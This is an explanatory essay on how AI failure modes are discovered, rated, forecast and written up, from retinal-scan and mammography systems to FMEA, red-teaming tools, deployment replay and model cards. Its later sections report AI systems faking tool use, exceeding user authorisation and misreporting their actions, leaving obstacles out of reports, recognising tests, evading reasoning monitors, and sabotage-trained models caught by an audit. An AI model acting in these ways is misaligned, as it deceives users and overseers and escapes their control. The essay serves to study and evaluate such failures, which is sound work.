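# How AI failure modes are documented, and how that affects whether operators trust or bypass a system

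## What is a known failure mode, and what does it mean to trust a system that has one?

A failure mode of an AI system is a repeatable way it goes wrong under conditions that someone can describe. For example, a speech recogniser may garble one regional accent, or a coding assistant may invent function names whenever the software library is obscure. Developers find many failure modes before release and write some of them down, and operators find others on the job. Whether operators then follow the system, check it, ignore it or switch it off depends partly on which failures they know about. Researchers were studying this in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals long before language models existed.

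De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) reported an example in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. They tested a system from the AI company DeepMind that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently the patient needs a specialist. On scans of 997 patients from a Topcon scanner, the system got the urgency wrong 5.5% of the time, about as often as the two best of the eight human experts who read the same scans. On scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's scanner, the Heidelberg Spectralis, its error rate was 46.6%.

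The errors began in the first of the system's two neural networks, which labels every region of the scan by tissue type. The second network reads the resulting map and picks the referral. The team had trained the labelling network only on Topcon scans. Tissue looks different on a Spectralis scan, and the network compensated for the difference by drawing in extra retinal layers, which gave the referral network a bad map. The team then added 152 Spectralis scans to the labelling network's training data and left the referral network unchanged, which reduced the error rate on those 116 patients to 3.4%.

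### Errors, failure modes, incidents and limitation statements

A single wrong referral is an error. The system made 55 of them on the Topcon scans, and a clinician who knew only that number could not say which patients to worry about. The Spectralis errors are another matter: anyone who knows the make of the machine can predict trouble before the patient sits down. That makes them a failure mode, and it became a *known* failure mode on the day the developer's team saw the result, whether or not they told anybody. (They did tell people, by publishing it.)

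An incident needs harm, or a near miss, in actual use. If a clinic ran the original version on scans from its Spectralis machine and a patient with a fast-moving disease went home marked "observation only", that would be an incident. DeepMind's 46.6% result was not one, because the team was testing on scans of past patients. A limitation statement is the passage in a manual, a research paper or an on-screen box that would have warned the clinic about the problem. It can become outdated if, for example, a manual still includes the warning about Spectralis scans after the developer has fixed the problem.

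It is hard to decide how finely to describe the conditions in which a system fails. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system for reading mammograms on 115,973 women from five British screening services. Overall, it found more cancers than the first human reader, with a slightly higher rate of false alarms. Performance was much the same across the three equipment makers in the study, so a table with one row per maker would have shown nothing wrong. But one maker, Hologic, had two models of machine in use, and the system flagged 10.9% of women scanned on the newer model for further tests, compared with 6.3% on the older one. A higher flag rate does not necessarily mean a higher error rate, and only 4,692 women were scanned on the newer model. Still, Kelly and colleagues, several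 of whom work at Google, treat the difference as a shift in the images that calls for local adjustment, which seems right.

An automated system is usually said to fail when it falls short of a widely accepted standard or expectation. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asks whose expectation counts and where the system ends. For example, several patient monitors may each work to specification but together produce so many alarms that nurses stop responding. Chiou worries that labels affect who gets blamed. Investigators look at the software when a problem is called "automation failure" and at the operator when it is called "human performance", so they may overlook the organisation that knew of the problem and bought the equipment anyway. Similarly, in the eye-scan case, if a hospital installs a Topcon-trained system on Spectralis machines, the fault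 could lie with the training data or with the purchase.

### Who knows about the failure

The developer is the organisation that builds the system and tests it before release, in this case DeepMind. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital. The operator is the person who works with the outputs, such as a clinician. Usage varies. European law uses "provider" for roughly the developer's role, and some AI companies use "operator" for a business that builds a product on their model. Here, such a business is a deployer, or a developer in its own right.

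Failure modes then fall into groups according to who knows about them. The table is based on a hypothetical clinic that owns both machines and uses the original eye-scan system.

| | Operator knows | Operator does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer knows** | The manual warns against Spectralis scans, and the clinicians have read it. | The developer has the 46.6% figure; the clinicians have heard only about expert-level accuracy. |
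| **Developer does not know** | The clinicians have noticed bad referrals from one machine and have told nobody outside. | Nobody has compared the machines. |

Shared knowledge is the best of these positions, but plenty can still go wrong. The clinician may receive a scan that doesn't show which machine produced it. She may overgeneralise and start doubting the system on Topcon scans too. The developer may also retrain the system and reduce the error rate to 3.4% without her being told, so she keeps discounting its Spectralis referrals.

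If only the developer knows about a failure mode, the operator can't know when to be careful. She has a sensible reason to follow the system on Spectralis scans, since it has worked well for her on Topcon scans, so it would be unfair to call her careless. She can be uninformed even if the developer hid nothing, because a warning may reach the hospital's purchasing office but never be passed on to her.

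If operators' knowledge of a failure isn't shared, it protects only their own patients. The clinic works around the bad machine, but the developer ships the next version with the same flaw, and another hospital has to discover it for itself. The clinicians may also be mistaken. A system that errs on one patient in eighteen will occasionally have a bad week by chance, and someone will wrongly blame the scanner. In the mammography study, Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week in both the software's and the human readers' results, which made it hard to tell a change in the system from a change in who had come for screening.

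People can't warn about a failure mode or guard against it until someone discovers it, and how long that takes depends a good deal on the kind of mistake. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system silently at 12 London screening sites, with no effect on anyone's care, using a threshold they had set on images from about 2016. After two weeks, the system was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Because excess flags are visible immediately, the team could reset the threshold. Missed cancers take longer to detect, and in the earlier part of the study the researchers needed up to 39 months of follow-up to count them. Failure modes that consist of misses are therefore likely to stay hidden far longer than those that consist of false alarms, and they are often more dangerous.

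### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still relies on, distinguishes trusting a system from using it, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the operator does with the output. Beliefs about the system influence trust, trust influences what the operator intends to do, and the operator acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. A clinician may trust the system and still not open it because it takes too long to load. Another may doubt it but follow it anyway because there are forty scans left before lunch. Researchers therefore can't measure trust by measuring reliance, or reliance by measuring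 trust.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capability and distrust when it falls short. They add two properties that matter when a system has known failure modes. *Resolution* is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole.

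The eye-scan figures show why a clinician's trust needs to vary with the case rather than just match the system's average accuracy. Moorfields, the London hospital in the study, had 28 Topcon machines and 9 Spectralis machines contributing scans. If it had run the original system on all of them, with equal traffic on each, the overall error rate would have been about 15.5%. A clinician who expected the system to be right roughly 85% of the time would have matched that average, but she would have trusted it too little on Topcon scans, where it was right about 94% of the time, and too much on Spectralis scans, where it was right about 53% of the time.

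Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust," and the same figures show why. On Topcon scans, a top specialist who always deferred to the system would have lost no accuracy and perhaps gained a percentage point (the two best had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% from the scan alone), and the six weaker experts would have gained more. On Spectralis scans, the original system made 54 errors on 116 patients, while five retina specialists made between 2 and 4 each on the same patients. The specialists also had photographs and clinical notes, but that advantage was too small to change the conclusion. Raising clinicians' trust across the board would have slightly improved accuracy on Topcon scans and led to many more errors on Spectralis scans.

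Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can help operators trust a system appropriately: its performance (its record), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers meant it for). Any of these could have alerted a clinician to the Spectralis problem. She could have seen a record of errors for each type of scanner, known that the labelling network was trained only on Topcon scans, or read that its designers had built it for those scans. DeepMind's team had also trained five copies of the network, and the five maps they produced for each Spectralis scan differed greatly. A clinician comparing those maps would have had good reason to stop and read the scan herself, even if she knew nothing about scanner brands.

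Lee and See had in mind a person supervising a machine and deciding whether to accept what it does. Chiou considers their definition of trust robust but thinks this way of applying it reaches its limit with more autonomous systems in open-ended settings, where people and machines depend on each other's decisions and the situation keeps changing. That concern has some merit for AI agents that take hundreds of actions between human checks, because it is much less clear what "the case at hand" is. The distinction between trust and reliance still holds, as does the point about averages.

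### Misuse, disuse, overrides and bypasses

The standard names for reliance gone wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 reviewed how people deal with automation. *Use*, in their terms, is the operator's voluntary choice to switch the automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring or to decide badly. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use, and they name false alarms as a common cause. They also have a category for managers and designers, *abuse*, which covers automating a task without due regard for what that does to the people who remain. A hospital that halved the time for reading each scan because "the AI does most of it" would qualify, and would presumably get more misuse as a result. (In current writing on AI safety "misuse" usually means deliberate use of a model to do harm. Over-reliance and under-reliance are the safer words.)

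Both faults occur in the same line of work, as *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) noted for the US Army. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

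A recent screening trial seems to show the less visible fault of trusting a system too little. According to *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, a team led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute found signs that radiologists rely less on a flag from software than on one from a colleague. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, apparently about the same trial, adds that recalls initiated by the software were much more likely to turn out to be cancer. This would be expected if radiologists wanted stronger evidence before acting on a software flag, in which case they probably dismissed some correct flags.

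Two opposing tendencies make people prone to these faults. Automation bias is relying on an aid instead of checking for oneself, so that the operator follows wrong advice or misses something because the aid did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement after seeing an algorithm err, even where the algorithm is more accurate.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act puts this duty on providers and so deals poorly with two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which it is used. The objection applies to the eye clinic, where a clinician who knows about automation bias in general but nothing about Spectralis scans has little idea when to doubt the system.

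Rejecting one of a system's outputs is different from rejecting the system. An operator *overrides* a system when she rejects a single output but keeps using the system. For example, a clinician reads "routine", looks at the scan and refers the patient urgently. A *bypass* is a standing practice of working around the system, silencing it or switching it off. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. One clause covers disregarding or reversing an output in a particular situation, and another covers interrupting the system with a stop button, although an emergency stop is not in itself a standing practice.

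Neither overriding nor bypassing a system is good or bad in itself. Until the retraining, a clinic would have been right to bypass the system on Spectralis scans and send them all straight to a human reader. A clinic that switched the system off on both machines would have lost good advice on the Topcon scans. One practical advantage of overriding is that it can leave a record of the system's advice next to the clinician's decision, so someone can later count the disagreements for each machine. Once a clinic stops running the system on a scanner, it has no new advice to compare and may not notice when a later version fixes the problem.

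## How do developers find failure modes before release?

DeepMind's team discovered the Spectralis failure by testing its eye-scan system on a second manufacturer's machine. If the team had tested only on Topcon scans, the first clinic with a Spectralis would have discovered the failure instead, probably after it harmed a patient. So it matters a great deal where developers look for failures. They can reason from the design, sort test results into groups, attack the system on purpose, or replay what people did with an earlier version.

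### Listing failures on paper

Engineers can carry out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) before they have a working system, by going through a description of the design part by part. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) divides the work into four steps. The engineers set the scope, list the ways each part could fail, work out the causes and effects of each failure, and score each one by its worst potential consequence. They then recommend ways to reduce the risk.

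The score is the product of three ratings, each from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the consequences would be, occurrence (O) is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection (D) is how likely it is to slip past the existing checks, so a high D is bad. The result is the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) works through an example in which a model looks for lesions on cancer patients' scans. One failure gets a severity score of 8 and a detection score of 10, because staff would be unlikely to notice it. Another gets a severity score of 5 and a detection score of 3, because the output would look wrong to anyone reading it. If the two were equally common, the first failure's priority number would be more than five times the second's.

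Multiplying the ratings can also hide differences that matter. Suppose the eye clinic's engineers consider a failure in which the system marks a fast-moving disease "observation only". They rate it 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, for a score of 9 × 2 × 5 = 90. Needlessly urgent referrals do less harm but happen more often and are easier to spot, so they get 5 × 6 × 3, which is also 90. The two failures rank equally, although the first could blind a patient and the second mostly wastes appointments. If the team acts only on scores above 100, it won't fix either failure.

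*Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022) lists this among the method's known shortcomings and warns that it can lead teams to ignore high-risk failures. The method multiplies the ratings as if they were amounts, but they are only ranks. On the occurrence scale in the medical example, the lowest grade covers failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases and the highest covers those in more than 5%. Failures in the highest grade are therefore at least 500 times as frequent as those in the lowest, but the higher grade raises the score only tenfold. A simple remedy is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score.

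The ratings are even less reliable for failures that nobody has measured. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to a language model's alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. Its example is "deceptive alignment", a failure that arises when training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. Writing this down is useful because it forces the team to ask how it would notice the failure. But nobody has data on how often such a failure occurs, so the occurrence rating is an opinion.

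Some engineers now use language models to draft these analyses. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such work, reports that the models speed up the writing and suggest failures, but rate them inconsistently, and that people still have to check the results. With or without a model's help, the list contains only the failures that somebody thought of. An engineer might well have asked what would happen with a different scanner, but would have found it much harder to foresee that the network would draw extra layers of retina.

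### Breaking results down by subgroup

Once a system works, its developer can test it on cases with known answers and compute the error rate for each group of cases separately. In the eye-scan study, the pooled error rate for both scanners would have been 9.8%, which wouldn't alarm many people, and the Spectralis problem shows up only when the results are separated by scanner.

Developers can measure a system's error rate for a group only if the test set includes that group and somebody recorded the attribute that defines it. The measurement also becomes less reliable as the group gets smaller. If the system makes 2 errors on 20 patients, its measured error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

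Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Twenty yes-or-no attributes (over 60 or not, diabetic or not, and so on) give 760 groups that combine two attributes. Even if the system performed equally well on all of them, testing each one at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 38 by chance. Developers therefore need to confirm poor performance in a flagged group on fresh data before they call it a failure mode.

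Automatic methods can search for groups of cases on which a system performs poorly, even if nobody has labelled those groups. A neural network converts each case into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for cases it treats as similar. The method looks for clusters of similar cases with a high error rate, and a person or a language model then tries to describe what the cases in each cluster have in common, such as "scans with a grainy background". Because the method searches for high-error clusters, it will find some even when errors are random. The description is therefore useful only if someone gathers new grainy scans and the system fails on those too.

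Such a search might have picked out the Spectralis scans even if no one had recorded which scanner was used, but it could not have if the test set contained only Topcon scans.

### Attacking the system, by hand and with AI agents

A general-purpose language model has no obvious list of subgroups, because people can ask it anything. Developers therefore use red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. The testers start with their own expertise and a list of behaviours that the developer wants to prevent. They produce transcripts, each of which proves that a failure is possible.

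Those transcripts are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into the same failure, because the testers chose their prompts to provoke failures. The findings also depend on who the testers are. A chemist will notice a dangerous error in a synthesis recipe that a lawyer would miss, and a team that speaks only English won't find failures in Tamil.

AI agents can now do part of this work. *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" describing what to explore. An AI agent then tests the target model over several turns of conversation, with simulated users and tools, and Petri scores and summarises the target's behaviour. Anthropic estimates that testing one hypothesis takes only minutes of hands-on effort. For the first release, the company ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models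 and elicited deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and cooperation with human misuse.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the tool, and changes to make them more realistic, because models were recognising them as tests. It also mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had used Petri in its research. In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, a second open-source tool for automated behavioural evaluations. In May 2026, it handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it helps that another organisation now maintains the test.

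An audit with an independent owner can still miss bad models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit would catch them. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and gave them, along with two benign models, to a human auditor working with an automated agent. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either benign model. Coin tosses would label all five models correctly one time in 32, so the result probably wasn't luck. But this was an easy test, since the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Anthropic was also testing its own audit.

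### Estimating failures too rare to see

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, it can rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 clean tests can't show that. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million of them. The tests must also resemble real use and be independent of each other, so a thousand rewordings of the same question don't count as a thousand tests.

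A clean result doesn't show that some queries came much closer to causing a failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures at a larger scale. It measures each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might refuse two requests for a poison recipe, even though one would succeed once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion.

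They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that among the most dangerous queries the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the most dangerous 0.1% have one of at least 1%. The natural logarithm of the probability goes from −6.9 to −4.6, shrinking in magnitude by a third. If it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold step, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. The developer therefore has reason to expect more dangerous queries in use than any seen in testing.

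Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by having a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to predict how bad the worst would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

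The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (about fiftyfold), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries. Given that average, the other 28% of forecasts must typically have been off by a factor of a thousand or more. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so these misses were small in absolute terms. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

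A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. The average forecasting error was only about 1.5-fold. They also forecast whether models given different roles, such as a sales or medical assistant, would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Overall, their method had less than half the average error of the simpler one, but its lead was much smaller when no role had yet triggered the behaviour, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

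A model can also be risky when no single query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 people each send a query with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, about ten of them will get one. Jones and colleagues' method also covers this case, but it assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which is no longer true if an attacker changes tactics.

Even an accurate forecast doesn't show what a rare failure looks like, and developers need examples to find the cause. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating transcripts that contain a given behaviour but are otherwise typical of what the model would write by itself. It measures how realistic and varied the transcripts are and how many runs of the model it takes to build each method. None of the earlier training methods did better than a simple baseline, which samples until the behaviour turns up, keeps those transcripts,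 and trains a copy of the model on them. But if a behaviour occurs once in a million transcripts, the baseline needs a million samples on average to find a single example.

### Replaying real conversations

Red-team prompts are unlike ordinary use, so they are a poor guide to how often a failure will happen. OpenAI has tried to fix this by testing new models on conversations that users had with older ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the procedure. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and another language model counts the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. The team then makes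 the same counts on real traffic after release and compares them with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although the procedure included a change they made after the model's release.

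The replay was compared with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The Challenging Prompts were right in 7 of 13, about what chance would give. Although 13 cases is a small sample, this is fairly strong evidence that hard prompts predict everyday rates poorly.

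The replay was less impressive at forecasting the rates themselves. The team compared it with a simple baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average under the scoring rule the team had chosen in advance. Of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot, it beat the baseline in 8. Developers don't know beforehand which rates will change, though, so the replay is most useful as a warning that something is about to get worse.

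The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product, and have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Calculator hacking is also their best evidence that the audit can find new failures. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when they later tested a replay for that model. But this is only one fairly common failure, and they already knew about it when they ran the audit.

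Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. Developers can't safely run an untested model on live systems, because the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Williams and colleagues avoided live systems by having a language model simulate the tools. They gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A second model, used to distinguish real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without these resources for the simulator, the rate was 11.6%.

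OpenAI has since used the approach in a release decision. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cites a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Finding failure modes before release is harder for outside researchers, because the best evidence comes from private conversations that often only the developers have, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts from it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That seems accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but WildChat contains little of the agent work that people now use these models for.

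Replay is also unlikely to find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also won't show how people will use abilities that only the new model has.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests can mislead because a language model, unlike an eye-scan system, may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

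Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each complete transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated for alignment, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about the people or systems that oversee it. The table shows the frequency for each measure.

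| | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

(Scheming is covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. Reward hacking is getting a good score without doing the task properly.)

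The first column is less worrying than it looks because it shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The other columns matter more because nobody prompted the model to think about tests. In more than a quarter of the scheming tests, its reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated. According to the monitoring model, such thoughts were also more likely to affect its decisions in those tests than in the replayed conversations. A pass on a scheming test is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it detects no sign of being tested, if its reasoning identified the scenario as a test.

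Replayed conversations mostly avoid this problem because they look almost the same as real use. But they can't replace the scheming tests, because ordinary chats rarely give a model a chance to sabotage its developer. Developers have to invent situations that do, and those are the ones models recognise as tests.

The problem seems to be getting worse. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November with two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He concludes that, without a change of course, it is safe to assume that future versions will always know when they are being tested. That goes further than the finding, which covers signs of awareness and not how much the model's behaviour changes. He also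 quotes a finding, at least as serious, that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Two of the three measures in the table depend on such monitors, as do the counts of misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's replays, so a low count becomes less reassuring as models get better at evading them.

### Fixing, restricting, documenting or withholding

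A developer that has found a failure mode can try to fix it, as DeepMind did with the Spectralis scans. The developer then has to repeat earlier tests, because a change that fixes one failure can cause another. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks had declined and adjusted what the models refuse, which only partly solved the problem.

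A developer can also restrict use. For the original eye-scan system, that would have meant allowing only Topcon scans. Restrictions can apply to particular users too. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and how well this works depends on how accurate the flagging is.

The developer can also release the system anyway and document the failure, which leaves operators to deal with it. If the failure is bad enough, the developer can withhold the system. The developer can also withdraw it after release, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, but by then people have already used it.

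On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in those two respects. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not say which ones. Without the evaluations' names or scores, outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's standard was.

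The failure may have been partly a side effect of making the model more persistent. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes progress on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to weigh persistence against staying within permissions. The two could conflict because a model that has learned not to stop at obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

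OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That sounds close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1, although OpenAI may have measured it differently or found it milder. This time OpenAI released the models and documented the fault, apparently in a system card section headed "Blocker Deception".

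## How are failure modes written down and passed on?

OpenAI found, and disclosed in a system card, that the GPT-6.2 models are more likely than their predecessor to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A programmer who reads the models' reports every day may never open the card. What she knows about the failure depends on how OpenAI described it, whether her employer noticed it, and whether anyone told her.

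### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that developers release each model with a one- to two-page record. They were reacting to commercial products, such as face recognition, whose systematic errors had come to light only after release, when the people affected complained. Their template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

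Developers can record failures in several of these sections. Under intended use, the developer lists uses that are out of scope. The paper's sample wording is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens." (A token is a word or part of a word.) Under factors, the developer considers groups of people, the surroundings, and the instruments that capture the input. If DeepMind had filled in this section for its eye-scan system, it would have had to consider scanners.

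The developer also lists which factors could affect performance and which ones it tested, and explains any difference. The sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs lists camera type, lighting and skin type as possible factors, but the results cover only age and gender because the public dataset had no labels for the others. A deployer can learn as much from the list of untested factors as from the results, because it shows where the program's performance is unknown.

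For a yes-or-no classifier, the template includes four error rates, two of which are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the program labels "smiling". The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong. An operator sees the labels without knowing which are correct, so she needs the false discovery rate to judge how far to trust a "smiling" label.

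For the smile detector, that rate was much higher for older men than for anyone else, but the sample card shows this only in a chart. Its written caveats cover the missing data on skin type and the use of just two gender categories, but don't mention older men. A reader would have to spot the failure mode in the chart and then work out what to do about it.

Mitchell and colleagues also wrote a card for a program that scores how toxic a comment is. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 performed much more evenly. The template therefore includes the version and how it differs from earlier ones, so that readers can match known bugs to the right release.

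"Model Cards for Model Reporting", which introduced the template, acknowledges that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. It also says that standards are unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon.

### A one-page label for clinicians

Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a wide readership that included software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published the "Model Facts" label for a narrower readership of clinicians. It is a single page, similar to the label on a medicine. Their example covers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

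The page has performance figures and directions for use, followed by warnings. One warning is that clinicians should not use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the team had neither trained nor tested it there. Another line sets out when to stop using the model altogether. The model card template has no prompt for stopping criteria, which are useful because they give staff written grounds for a bypass in advance.

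Whoever writes a short label has to choose which failures to include. A label with room for five warnings will probably list the five its writers consider most serious, and a clinician could reasonably take the list as complete.

### Why a model's card can miss the system's failures

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. Operators work with the whole system. A bank's chatbot, for example, includes a language model, the bank's instructions to it, a search tool that finds relevant documents, filters that block some answers, and a screen. Any of these can fail even if everything in the model's card is accurate.

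The eye-scan system, for example, had two networks. If DeepMind had tested the referral network alone on accurate tissue maps, a card for that network could truthfully have reported excellent results for both makes of scanner, because the Spectralis errors began in the other network.

Small faults in the parts can also add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bank's search tool finds the right document for 90% of questions, and the model answers correctly 98% of the time when it has that document. The model's card would give 98%, but customers would get a correct answer about 88% of the time, assuming the wrong document always leads to a wrong answer.

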